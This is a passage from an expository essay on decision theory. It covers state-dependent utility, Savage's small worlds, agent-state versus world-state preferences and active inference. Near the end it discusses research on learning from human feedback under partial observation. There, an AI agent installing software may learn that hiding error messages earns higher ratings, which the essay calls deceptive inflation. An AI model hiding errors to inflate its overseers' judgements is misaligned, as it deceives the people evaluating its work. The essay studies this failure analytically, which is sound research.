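Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, describes a case in which no such exchange is possible. The economist Jacques Drèze published Aumann and Savage's letters as an appendix to one of his essays. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, analyzes the case in detail and calls the man in it Mr. Smith.

Mr. Smith's wife is seriously ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, so she wants to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets on the outcome. But money may not be worth the same to him if she dies, so the bets he accepts may not show how likely he thinks she is to survive.

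Baccelli describes several ways he might react. Suppose first that Mr. Smith thinks each outcome has probability 1/2. If his wife lives, $x is worth x to him. If she dies, he will become more cautious, and $x will be worth only √x. Offer him a choice between a bet on her death and a bet on some event that has probability 1/10 and can happen only if she lives. (It could be that she lives and a one-in-five raffle ticket also wins.) His choice depends on the prize:

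| Prize | Bet on the 1-in-10 event | Bet on her death |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.5 × √100 = 5 |
| $9 | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 |

For $100 he bets on the unlikely event, and for $9 he bets on her death. This violates P4, and his bets don't rank the two events consistently by likelihood. Yet his beliefs are definite, and he isn't irrational. P4 requires a person to have the same attitude to risk in every state of the world, which, as Baccelli points out, rationality does not require.

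Mr. Smith might instead plan to give up all worldly things if his wife dies, so that $x would then be worth −x to him. Suppose she has a 1/3 chance of dying. A certain dollar is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 to him, so he prefers it to nothing. Given that she dies, he prefers nothing, which violates P3. P4 still holds, but he prefers a bet that pays a dollar if something impossible happens, which is worth 0 to him, to one that pays a dollar if she dies, which is worth −1/3. Inferring his beliefs from his bets would therefore give the absurd result that he thinks her death is less likely than an impossible event.

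Savage replied, much as he had about the picnic, that "$50 and the operation has failed" is a different consequence from "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Once the descriptions include the outcome of the operation, Mr. Smith no longer violates P3 or P4. Baccelli objects that we could remove every possible violation of P3 and P4 in the same way, so no one's preferences could violate either condition.

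Accepting the reply also means abandoning the kind of agent-state preference this section is about. "$50 and the operation has failed" describes a state of Mr. Smith only if any fact about the world counts as a state of him. A ranking of such consequences still mentions the world, because their descriptions include facts about it.

### Constant acts

More detailed consequences also create a problem for constant acts, which yield the same consequence in every state. Savage's theory includes a constant act for each consequence, but the encyclopedia article *Savage, Leonard James* points out that some consequences can occur only under certain conditions. An act that always yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" would have to yield it in states where the operation fails. Another constant act would have to give the picnicker a refreshing swim even when there is no water for miles. Even the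 omelet problem needs an act that makes a six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten.

So there is a trade-off in how detailed consequences should be. If they are coarse, like $50 or a tennis racket, constant acts are easy to imagine, since someone could promise Mr. Smith $50 whatever happens, but P3 and P4 can fail. If they are detailed enough to protect P3 and P4, many of the constant acts become impossible. Savage's revision of the picnic example replaces the first problem with the second.

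One could defend him by saying that the acts need not be available. Savage thought that a person who uses the theory to check her own decisions for consistency only has to ask what she *would* do in a given situation. This is reasonable for an act that merely happens not to be on offer. It is much less clear what Mr. Smith should imagine when we ask him about an act that yields a successful operation in the states where the operation fails. He could probably still give an answer, by thinking about how much he wants his wife to live. But then he is consulting a preference between consequences in order to rank the acts, and Savage wanted the ranking of acts to define that preference. (Jeffrey's framework, which ranks propositions, doesn't need constant acts.)

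### State-dependent utility

Instead of redescribing the consequences, we can let utility depend on the state openly. The expected utility of an act *f* is then

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s), s), summed over all states *s*.

This is a normal assumption in insurance economics, where the value of money can depend on a person's health. Its cost is that choices no longer determine probabilities. Pick any positive number k(s) for each state, and let K = Σ p(s)k(s). Define new probabilities and utilities by

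p′(s) = p(s)k(s) ÷ K and u′(x, s) = u(x, s) ÷ k(s).

Dividing by K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply p′(s) by u′(f(s), s), the two k(s) factors cancel, leaving p(s)u(f(s), s) ÷ K. This divides every act's expected utility by the same number, so the ranking of acts does not change.

Take p = (1/2, 1/2) and k = (3, 1). The products are 3/2 and 1/2, so K = 2 and the new probabilities are (3/4, 1/4). To see what this does to Mr. Smith, suppose that he would carry on after his wife's death but enjoy everything half as much, so that $x would be worth x/2. He can take a bet that pays $100 if she lives or one that pays $100 if she dies. Each row below describes the same man's choices:

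| Chance she lives | Chance she dies | Worth of $x if she lives | Worth of $x if she dies | Bet on life | Bet on death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | x | x/2 | 50 | 25 |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | x/3 | x/2 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | x/2 | x/2 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

The top row contains his real beliefs. The middle row comes from k = (3, 1) and the bottom row from k = (2, 1). In all three rows, the bet on life is worth exactly twice the bet on death. The ratio between the values of any other two acts also stays the same from row to row.

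This version of Mr. Smith satisfies all of Savage's postulates, including P3 and P4. But Savage's theorem represents his choices with the bottom row, because that is the only one in which money has the same value in both states. In that row, his wife has a 2/3 chance of surviving, though he thinks her chance is 1/2. So P3 and P4 guarantee that *some* utility function that doesn't depend on the state of the world fits his choices, but not that it is his. Baccelli also considers a husband so devastated that no sum of money would matter to him after his wife's death. Her death is then a null event, and the theorem gives it probability 0, whatever he believes. Baccelli concludes that we can safely infer from such choices only that events that aren't null have positive probability.

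We also can't tell from Mr. Smith's bets how much he wants his wife to live. If we subtract 1,000 from every value in the top row that applies if she dies, both bets lose 500 and their order stays the same. The products p(s)u(x, s) are enough for an insurer who only wants to predict which bets he will take, but not for his wife, who wants to know what he believes.

### Two ways to recover the probabilities

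Drèze's approach, which Baccelli traces to a 1961 paper, treats the person as able to influence the events. Such influence can make bets harder to interpret. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target can miss on purpose, so his willingness to bet on a miss is weak evidence of his aim. Economists call this *moral hazard*. *States and Eventualities* proposes a conceptual remedy: what decision theorists call a state should be an "eventuality", which they implicitly assume to be independent of how they observe preferences. Drèze instead modeled the person's influence to deal with moral hazard and state-dependent utility together.

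An agent's influence over the probabilities can help rule out a rescaled description, as a variation on the table shows. The rescaling worked because every act had the same K, but an act that changes the probabilities also changes K. Suppose Mr. Smith has $100, and for $5 he can hire a second surgeon who would raise his wife's chance from 0.5 to 0.6. On his real beliefs and values, not hiring the surgeon is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, and hiring her is worth 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 76, so he pays. After rescaling with k = (3, 1), not hiring is worth 75 ÷ 2 = 37.5. Hiring raises K to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so it is worth 76 ÷ 2.2, or about 34.5. The rescaled Mr. Smith would not hire her, so the payment is evidence against the rescaled description.

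Adding a large fixed loss if his wife dies could rescue that description, but not for every amount of wealth. The real Mr. Smith would pay up to a sixteenth of whatever he has, while the rescaled one with a fixed loss would pay less the richer he was. The larger limitation is that the method requires the agent to have influence over the event. In the original story Mr. Smith can do nothing about the operation, and an expert who forecasts a recession usually can't cause or prevent it.

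In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler use a second set of preferences to derive both probabilities and utilities, without requiring a person's preferences in one state to resemble those in another. As Baccelli explains the method, ordinary choices between acts first give the products p(s)u(x, s). The person then ranks hypothetical lotteries over pairs such as "she has died and you have $100". Each lottery states the probabilities of its pairs, so his answers reveal u(x, s) without depending on his own beliefs. Dividing the products by these utilities gives p(s).

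Suppose we tell Mr. Smith to assume that his wife has a 1/2 chance of living, and he is then indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. A dollar is therefore worth twice as much to him if she lives. If he is also indifferent between these prizes in real bets, his own probability that she lives must be 1/2. If he instead needed $300 on her death to match $50 on her life, his probability would be 3/4. The $300 would be worth as much to him as $150 if she lives, so p × 50 = (1 − p) × 150, where p is his probability that she lives.

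The method works only if the two sets of preferences are consistent. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalizes the result, requires them to agree within each state. For example, if a man prefers more money to less in real choices, given that his wife dies, he must also do so in hypothetical ones. Karni and Mongin, in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000), found that the original system yields unique probabilities but that a 1983 variant doesn't, because it depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, stayed within Savage's framework. The probabilities they derived were not unique, and they used an economic argument to select one.

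Each hypothetical outcome could happen, unlike Savage's impossible acts, but the comparisons are stranger. Mr. Smith can say what he would choose if he thought his wife had a 1/2 chance of living. But the method also asks him to compare a lottery in which she probably lives with one in which she probably dies. No choice between bets could present him with that comparison, because he has the same beliefs about her survival whichever bet he considers. Baccelli accepts this and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. I think that's hard to avoid when the agent, like Mr. Smith, can't affect the outcome.

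### Small worlds

Savage had already found a version of this difficulty in a case less dramatic than the operation, an everyday purchase. In his example, Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his money. How much he would enjoy each choice depends on later events, although it is natural to treat the three as certain enjoyments. The convertible is fragile, and makes up for that only if Jones gets the long vacation he hopes for somewhere warm and scenic. He would regret buying either car if a family illness caused a financial emergency, and be glad he had bought it if prices rose sharply.

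"Owning a convertible" is therefore a consequence in a coarse description of Jones's problem and an act in a finer one. In the finer description, its results depend on his vacation, his family's health and inflation. Savage called the coarse description a *small world* and the complete one the *grand world*. A state of the small world is a set of grand-world states, and a consequence in the small world is a grand-world act. He suspected that this refinement never ends, and called a consequence "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated".

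He then worked out when a small world gives the right answers. If it satisfies his postulates, the utilities always come out right: the utility of owning a convertible is its average utility in the grand world. The probabilities may come out wrong. Let *h* and *g* be two small-world consequences, with *h* better on average, and let P be the person's real probabilities. The probability of an event *B* that fits her small-world bets is

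Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) ÷ E(h − g),

where E(h − g) is the average advantage of *h* over *g*, and E(h − g | B) is the average advantage if *B* happens.

This is the same rescaling as before, with the advantage of *h* over *g* replacing *k*. Suppose Jones thinks that a sunny summer and a rainy one are equally likely, and that a convertible is better than no car by 3 in a sunny summer and by 1 in a rainy one. The average advantage is 2, so Q(sunny) = (1/2 × 3) ÷ 2 = 3/4. If the prize in a raffle is the convertible, Jones will bet as though the chance of a sunny summer were 3/4.

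A cash prize might expose the distortion. If cash is worth the same to Jones in any weather, he will be indifferent between winning it in a sunny summer and in a rainy one, although he strongly prefers to bet on sun when the prize is the car. This difference violates P4. But if the weather changes the value of every prize in the same proportion, his bets satisfy P4 and the distortion stays hidden. Savage's mathematical example has this form.

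The probabilities are right when E(h − g | B) = E(h − g), which means that learning *B* doesn't change how much better *h* is than *g*. Savage was confident of this for a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum, because the number drawn normally affects a person's life only through the prize. He thought there was little danger of being misled in practice, but admitted he had no usable test, since checking the condition requires knowing a lot about the grand world. The operation example suggests that he was too optimistic, because a wife's death affects the value of nearly anything her husband could win.

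Adding detail to the small world doesn't fully solve the problem either. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds because only there can people examine all their judgements in advance and revise them until they are consistent. Each added detail makes that harder. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, treats a small world as something people construct to think about a decision, and an expected-utility analysis as an argument that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. The comparison is good for Jones if what matters to him about the car is as unrelated to his bets as the numbers in the drum are.

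How much detail an agent state needs also depends on why the agent wants it. The gauge keeper values a "warm" reading for its own sake, so its value to her is settled once she has seen it. Another keeper might like the same reading only because it usually means her plants will survive the night. For this second keeper, seeing "warm" is a small-world consequence, and its value depends on whether the room is actually warm.

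## When do the two kinds of preference rank every action alike?

The keeper likes a "warm" reading only because it usually means that her plants will survive. She could plan by giving each reading a number and choosing the action with the highest expected number. With the right numbers, she would act just as if she valued the plants directly. Whether such numbers exist depends on the link between the greenhouse and the gauge, and on what she can do. In this section, an agent state is an observation, except in one example about memory, and no action changes the link.

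Write *w* for a world state, *i* for an agent state, and K(i | w) for the probability of *i* in world *w*. Let *u* be a utility function over world states and *v* a utility function over agent states. If an action gives each world the probability p(w), the expected value of *v* is

Σ p(w) × [Σ K(i | w) v(i)],

where the outer sum runs over worlds and the inner one over agent states. The inner sum is the average value of *v* in world *w*. It depends only on the world, so it is itself a utility function over worlds, which we can call Kv.

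Any agent-state preference *v* therefore ranks actions exactly as the world-state preference Kv does. For example, the gauge keeper values a "warm" reading at 1 and a "cold" one at 0, and her gauge is right nine times in ten, so Kv is 0.9 for a warm room and 0.1 for a cold one. Someone who cared only about the room, with those values, would make the same choices. This also holds over a winter if each person adds up her values night by night, because the expected total is the sum of the nightly expectations.

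Going from *u* to *v* is harder. Suppose that some *v* ranks every possible action as *u* does, including gambles that give the worlds any probabilities. For any world *w*, there is a probability *q* at which *u* ranks *w* equal to a gamble that gives *u*'s best world with probability *q* and its worst world otherwise. Kv must yield the same *q*, or it would rank some gamble differently. Kv therefore equals *u* once we rescale it to match *u* at the best and worst worlds. Rescaling *v* rescales Kv in the same way, because the probabilities of the agent states in each world add up to 1. So if any *v* ranks every action as *u* does, there is one for which Kv equals *u* exactly.

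When each world produces exactly one agent state, Kv gives each world the value of the agent state it produces. So we can rewrite *u* over agent states if and only if *u* is equal on all worlds that produce the same agent state. We can't rewrite the preference of the husband who minds throwing away a good egg, because he sees the same thing whether the egg in the bin was good or rotten. If every world produces a different agent state, we can rewrite any *u*.

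### Noisy links

With a noisy link, two worlds can produce the same reading and still differ in how often they produce it. This helps, because a difference in frequency can carry a difference in value. To reproduce the room keeper's values with the 90% gauge, we need

0.9 × v("warm") + 0.1 × v("cold") = 1 for a warm room, and

0.1 × v("warm") + 0.9 × v("cold") = 0 for a cold one.

The solution is v("warm") = 1.125 and v("cold") = −0.125. The first value is above 1 and the second is below 0 to make up for wrong readings.

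With her own values of 1 and 0, the gauge keeper also ranks every action as the room keeper does, since 0.9 and 0.1 are the room keeper's values multiplied by 0.8, with 0.1 added. But in a cold room she gains only 0.4 from turning on the heater, while the room keeper gains 0.5. If fuel cost 0.45 in the same units, she would leave the heater off and the room keeper would turn it on. With values of 1.125 and −0.125, the gauge keeper would also gain 0.5 and turn it on.

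These numbers are not her estimates of how likely the room is to be warm. If the room starts cold and she turns the heater on, the probability that it is warm given a "warm" reading is 0.93. If she leaves the heater off, that probability is only 0.5, because the room was less likely to be warm before the reading. Yet 1.125 is the right value for a "warm" reading in both cases, as long as a "cold" reading counts for −0.125.

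If a gauge is right with probability *r* in either room, then v("warm") = r ÷ (2r − 1) and v("cold") = −(1 − r) ÷ (2r − 1).

| Chance that the gauge is right | Value of "warm" | Value of "cold" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.125 | −0.125 |
| 0.6 | 3 | −2 |
| 0.51 | 25.5 | −24.5 |
| 0.5 | no solution | no solution |
| 0.1 | −0.125 | 1.125 |

A gauge that is right half the time shows "warm" equally often in both rooms, so Kv is the same for both, whatever *v* is. A gauge that is usually wrong is as useful as one that is usually right, but the keeper has to prefer the reading "cold". The formulas also apply to the keeper's memory of the reading. If she remembers it correctly 19 times in 20, her memory matches the room with probability 0.86, and remembering "warm" and "cold" must be worth about 1.19 and −0.19 respectively.

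Because the values in the 0.51 row are so large, a small mistake about the gauge's accuracy can lead that keeper to choose badly. If the gauge is actually right with probability 0.52, her values make a warm room worth 1.5 and a cold one −0.5. She would then count the benefit of warmth as 2 instead of 1 and overspend on fuel.

For larger problems, we can treat K as a table with a row for each world and a column for each agent state. Kv is then a sum of the columns, each multiplied by the value *v* gives to its agent state. The functions we can build this way form the *column space* of K. We can rewrite *u* over agent states exactly when *u* lies in that space. If there are fewer agent states than worlds, some *u* lies outside it. Every *u* lies inside it if the rows are linearly independent, which means no row is a weighted sum of the others.

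The same condition is more intuitive when stated in terms of gambles over worlds. If two gambles give every agent state the same probability, they have the same expected value under any *v*, so they must under *u* too. Conversely, if the two gambles in every such pair have the same expected value under *u*, some *v* reproduces *u*, by a standard result in linear algebra. The rule for exact links is the special case in which each gamble is a single world.

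It isn't enough for each world to have its own pattern of readings. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a table of probabilities that shows this. Suppose it describes three rooms and a gauge with three lights:

| Room | Red light | Green light | Blue light |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| second | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| third | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

All three rows differ, so anyone who watched the gauge for long enough could work out which room it was in. But the third row is the average of the other two, so whatever value we give each light, the third room is worth the average of the first and second. A keeper who wants only the third room therefore can't express this as a preference about a single light.

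She could express it as a preference about two independent readings from the same room. Score red as 4, green as −4 and blue as 0. The average score is 1 in the first room, −1 in the second and 0 in the third. The product of two independent scores therefore averages 1, 1 and 0. If she values a pair of readings at 1 minus their product, the three rooms are worth 0, 0 and 1, as she wants. So whether an agent-state preference can match a world-state preference depends partly on how much the agent state holds. (It could also hold a belief about the room instead of raw readings.)

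### Agreement over the available actions

The general test covers how *v* ranks every conceivable gamble. A real keeper has only a few actions, so the two kinds of preference can rank all of them alike even when *v* fails that test.

Suppose the plants can catch blight. A warm room with healthy plants is worth 1, a warm room with blighted plants 0.4, and a cold room 0. The keeper's thermometer is exact but doesn't detect blight. The two warm worlds give the same reading but have different values, so no *v* reproduces *u*.

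Now suppose 25% of warm rooms are blighted whatever she does. The average warm room is worth 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.85. If she values a "warm" reading at 0.85 and a "cold" one at 0, she gets the expected value of every action right. Her number is too low by 0.15 for healthy rooms and too high by 0.45 for blighted ones, but healthy rooms are three times as common, so the errors cancel. Savage's Jones did the same when he valued a convertible at its average utility over everything his small world left out.

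A spray that cuts blight to 5% of warm rooms raises the true value of a warm room to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97, but the thermometer shows the same reading as before, so the room's value under *v* is still 0.85. In the table below, the room starts cold and the heater warms it with probability 0.6. One version of the spray works with the vent closed, and another needs the vent open, which lowers that probability to 0.55.

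| Action | Chance of a warm room | Share of warm rooms with blight | True value | Value according to *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heater off | 0.10 | 25% | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| heater on | 0.60 | 25% | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| heater on, spray with vent closed | 0.60 | 5% | 0.582 | 0.510 |
| heater on, spray with vent open | 0.55 | 5% | 0.534 | 0.468 |

With the closed-vent spray, *v* ranks spraying and not spraying equally, even though spraying improves the greenhouse. With the open-vent spray, *v* leads the keeper to give up a better greenhouse for a slightly higher chance of a "warm" reading. Changing the value of "warm" wouldn't help, because if she prefers "warm" to "cold", she will still rank the plain heater above the open-vent spray, and if she prefers "cold", she will leave the heater off.

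In general, *v* gets the differences between the available actions right if

Σ p(w) × [u(w) − (Kv)(w)]

is the same for every available action. The term in brackets is the error that *v* makes in each world. These errors can be large, as long as no action changes their average. With an exact link, it is enough that each agent state comes with the same mix of worlds whatever the agent does. We can then set v(i) to the average of *u* over that mix. Adding the spray breaks the condition because it changes how many warm rooms are blighted. If the spray ran all the time, whether the heater was on or off, the condition would hold again, with 0.97 as the value of "warm".

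Getting only the order right is easier still. Suppose the heater has three settings, which warm the room with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the highest setting always comes with the spray. The true values are 0.255, 0.51 and 0.873. Any keeper who prefers "warm" to "cold" ranks the settings correctly, even though the top setting's true advantage is larger than its advantage in the readings. But this agreement fails if she can also toss a coin between the lowest and highest settings. The coin toss gives her a "warm" reading with probability 0.6, the same as the middle setting, so she is indifferent between them, although the toss is worth 0.564 on average and the middle setting only 0.51.

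So an agent-state preference may work well for years, then fail when a new action becomes available. The keeper's good choices when she had only the heater give her little reason to trust her numbers once she also has the spray.

### Preferences in active inference

*Active inference* is a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world cause its sensations, and uses it both to interpret those sensations and to choose what to do. The agent's goals are a probability distribution over the states it prefers to be in or the observations it prefers to have, and it favours actions that bring it close to that distribution and reduce its uncertainty (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, 2024).

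Active inference can therefore express both kinds of preference, but as target probabilities instead of utilities. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that choosing these probabilities amounts to designing a reward function, although advocates often present the theory as doing without rewards.

A target for the room implies a target for the gauge. If the keeper's target probability for a warm room is *s*, and the gauge is right nine times in ten, her target probability for a "warm" reading must be

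0.9 × s + 0.1 × (1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8 × s.

Since *s* lies between 0 and 1, the target for "warm" must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. A target of 0.95 would require *s* = 1.0625, which isn't a probability.

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*. The two targets are compatible only if C_o = A × C_s, where C_o is the target distribution over observations, C_s is the target distribution over states, and A is the table of observation probabilities, with one column for each state. The target over observations must therefore be a mixture of the columns of A. In their example, each of two states produces its usual observation with probability 0.6, and the target over observations is 0.8 and 0.2. Solving for the target over states gives 2 and −1, which aren't probabilities.

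This differs from the column-space condition because utilities and target probabilities are converted in opposite directions. We get a room's utility by averaging the utilities of the readings it produces, but we get a reading's target probability by averaging its probability over the target distribution of rooms. With the 90% gauge, we can turn any utility function over rooms into one over readings, because utilities can be negative or larger than 1. But some targets over readings have no matching target over rooms, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

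A modeller can give an agent a target of 0.95 for "warm". The restriction applies only under the further assumption that observations depend on states in the target distribution just as they do in the agent's forecast. Champion and colleagues needed that assumption to derive, from a single definition, four common formulas for the *expected free energy*, the quantity that an active inference agent tries to minimize. They describe a dilemma in which the modeller must either choose compatible preferences or give up the theoretical connection between the formulas.

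Two of the four formulas show how preferences about states and observations compare. Each adds a *risk* to an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity measures how unpredictable the observations are once the state is known, and is the same in both formulas. The risk measures how far the agent's forecast F is from its target T. It is

Σ F × ln(F ÷ T),

summed either over states or over observations. Under the assumption about the target, Champion and colleagues show that the risk over observations is never larger than the risk over states.

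One might expect agents with compatible targets to rank actions alike, but they needn't. Say the target for a warm room is 0.9, so that the target for a "warm" reading is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The keeper has to choose between two heaters:

| Heater | Chance of a warm room | Chance of a "warm" reading | Risk over rooms | Risk over readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.092 | 0.042 |
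| strong | 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.025 |

The ambiguity is the same for both heaters because the gauge is equally unreliable in both rooms. A keeper who minimizes risk over rooms plus ambiguity therefore picks the weak heater, while one who minimizes risk over readings plus ambiguity picks the strong one. The ordinary room keeper also picks the strong heater, since she never wants less warmth. But a target of 0.9 means warmth nine times in ten, and the formula for risk penalizes a forecast above the target as well as one below it.

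A simulation by Torresan and colleagues shows another effect of measuring success by closeness to a target. Their agents had to move from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right, and considered up to 256 sequences of moves, six of which reached the goal. The agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated failing sequences above successful ones. They had rarely tried the failing sequences, so their forecasts for them were spread over many squares. When the target is concentrated on one square, a spread-out forecast can have a lower risk than a confident forecast of the wrong square. The agents still often reached the goal, because they picked each move by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that had it as the next step.

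One part of the expected free energy, the *pragmatic value*, behaves like an ordinary utility function. Another of the four formulas adds the information an agent expects to gain to the pragmatic value and puts a minus sign in front of the sum, because the agent minimizes expected free energy. The pragmatic value is the expected logarithm of the target probability of what the agent will observe. This amounts to using the utility function v(i) = ln T(i) over agent states, so everything said above about Kv applies to it.

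The limits on compatible targets then also limit how strongly the agent can want a reading. With a 90% gauge, its preferences for "warm" and "cold" readings can differ by at most ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2. With a 60% gauge, the maximum is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.4. If its preferences are to stay compatible with the link, an agent with a poor gauge can't want a "warm" reading much compared with new information, though its preference for a warm room has no such limit.

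### Recovering a judge's values from what she sees

With the column-space condition, we start from known values for worlds and look for matching values for agent states. Sometimes we instead know how a person judges what she sees and want to know how she values the world.

Lang and colleagues study this in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a method of training AI systems in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and the system learns from their choices. In Lang and colleagues' model, the person comparing them sees only observations, such as a log of a software installation but not the installation itself, and has to guess the rest. Earlier theory assumed that the person sees everything that happened.

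In this model, a world state is a whole sequence of states, **s**, and the judge sees a sequence of observations, **o**. A reward function R gives a number to each single state. The *return* G(**s**) is the total reward over the sequence, with later rewards possibly counting for less, and Γ is the rule that turns R into G. After seeing **o**, the judge gives each sequence of states the probability B(**s** | **o**). Her value for what she sees is therefore the average return,

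(BG)(**o**) = Σ B(**s** | **o**) G(**s**), summed over all sequences of states.

When she compares **o** with **o**′, she prefers **o** with probability σ(β × [(BG)(**o**) − (BG)(**o**′)]). The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently she picks the option she values more. If the two values are equal, she picks each option half the time.

Suppose that we know B and β, and have unlimited data about her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function G̃ fits all of her choices exactly when

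G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where *c* is any constant. The *kernel* of B, written ker B, contains every change to the return function that leaves her average unchanged for every observation. The *image* of Γ, written im Γ, contains every return function that comes from some reward function. They call the overlap between the two the *ambiguity*. Her choices determine G up to a constant if the only function in the overlap is zero, and otherwise they don't.

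The proof uses the fact that σ is one-to-one, so the probability of each choice determines the difference between her values for two observations. Together, these differences determine BG up to a constant. If two return functions have the same BG, their difference lies in the kernel of B. It also lies in the image of Γ, because both return functions come from reward functions.

In the blighted greenhouse, let the judge see only the exact thermometer and believe that 25% of warm rooms are blighted. She values a "warm" reading at 0.85, as before. But if healthy plants were worth 0.8 to her and blighted ones 1, the average would be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.85 as well. Someone who *likes* blight would therefore give exactly the same feedback, and no amount of it would show whether she wants the spray. (A world here is a single state, so every utility function is a possible return function and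 the image of Γ rules nothing out.)

With longer sequences, the image of Γ can remove the ambiguity. Lang and colleagues compare two cases in which an AI agent installs software and a person sees only a log. In one, the agent can hide error messages, and a successful installation produces the same log whether or not it does so. The person's feedback reveals only the average value she gives the two kinds of success, so a very high reward for success with errors hidden fits all her choices. A system that learned this reward would have a reason to hide errors.

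In the other case, a silent log may mean either that the agent successfully installed a second package or that it never tried. The judge's values for a silent log again give only an average of the returns for these two outcomes. But each return must be a sum of rewards for single states, and the sequences she can identify already determine the return for not trying. The average then determines the return for a silent success, provided she thinks both explanations are possible. So the ambiguity is zero even though she can't tell the two outcomes apart.

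They also tested the idea on these two examples with a simulated judge, using four combinations of example and settings. Ordinary training, which assumes that the judge sees everything, failed to find the best policy in all four. A version that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three. It failed once in the first example, where the ambiguity isn't zero, and they attributed its success in that example to luck.

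Ordinary training fails because it treats the judge's values for observations as values for the world. If the state fully determines the observation, training learns the return function K(BG), which averages G over what the judge believes and assigns that average to every world that looks the same. In the greenhouse, both kinds of warm room get 0.85. This is the *v* that worked as long as nobody could affect the blight.

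Lang and colleagues say that a policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to the truly best policy, if it scores higher with the judge and also makes her overestimate the result by more on average. A keeper who turns on only the heater, instead of using the open-vent spray, meets this definition. The heater alone scores 0.51 with the judge against 0.468 for the spray, and the judge's average overestimate is about 0.07 instead of 0.01. "Deceptive" seems too strong a word for this keeper, who hides nothing and only leaves untreated a problem that the judge can't see. The word is a much better fit for the agent that hides its error messages.

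The theorem assumes that we know the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that, when the ambiguity is zero, small enough errors about B cause only small errors in the inferred return. But their bound depends on how far B is from losing information, so it may be of little help with something like a 51% gauge. They also suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them, since people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment. In the greenhouse, that would mean asking the judge how much blight she expects when the thermometer shows "warm".

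## Can a preference about the world be restated as one about the agent's own information?

A thermometer reading doesn't show whether the plants have blight, so no assignment of values to readings made the keeper use the open-vent spray when she should have. But the keeper also knows whether she sprayed. Suppose we instead assign values to everything she has done and seen, so that an agent state is a history, or a memory that holds enough of one.

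Let *u* be a utility function over worlds, as before. The value of a history *h* is the average of *u* over the worlds the agent might be in, given that history:

v(h) = E[u | h] = Σ P(w | h) u(w), summed over worlds.

With this rule, a "warm" reading is worth 0.85 to the keeper if she turned on only the heater, and 0.97 if she also sprayed. The heater alone scores 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, and the open-vent spray scores 0.55 × 0.97 = 0.534. These are the true values of the two actions, so she sprays.

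### Why it works for every policy

Let P^π(h) be the probability of history *h* when the agent follows policy π. The average value of her histories is

Σ P^π(h) v(h) = Σ Σ P^π(h) P(w | h) u(w) = Σ P^π(w) u(w).

The first step substitutes the definition of *v*. The second step sums the joint probabilities of each world and every possible history, which gives that world's total probability. This is the law of total expectation. The right-hand side is the expected value of *u*, so the policy that is best for *v* is also best for *u*.

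The same values must work for every policy π, so P(w | h) must not depend on π. *Introduction*, a chapter on POMDPs in Mahajan's lecture notes, proves that it doesn't. The probability of a whole sequence of events is the product of the world's probabilities, such as the chance that a cold room warms up, and the probabilities that the agent picks each action given the history up to then. To find P(w | h), we divide the joint probability of *w* and *h* by the probability of *h*. The action probabilities depend only on *h*, so they are the same in the numerator and the denominator and cancel. Once the history records that the agent turned the heater on, how likely that action was doesn't affect P(w | h).

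In the ordinary greenhouse with the 90% gauge, the keeper might think at nightfall that the room is warm with probability 2/3. The heater keeps a warm room warm with probability 0.9 and warms a cold one with probability 0.6, so if the keeper turns it on, the room will be warm with probability 0.8. If the keeper leaves it off, that probability is 0.3.

| History | Chance of this reading after this action | Value of the history | Product |
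|---|---|---|---|
| heater on, "warm" | 0.74 | 0.973 | 0.72 |
| heater on, "cold" | 0.26 | 0.308 | 0.08 |
| heater off, "warm" | 0.34 | 0.794 | 0.27 |
| heater off, "cold" | 0.66 | 0.045 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.8 with the heater on and 0.3 with it off, as the proof requires. For a whole winter, we can apply the same argument to each night and add the results.

### Beliefs, memory and timing

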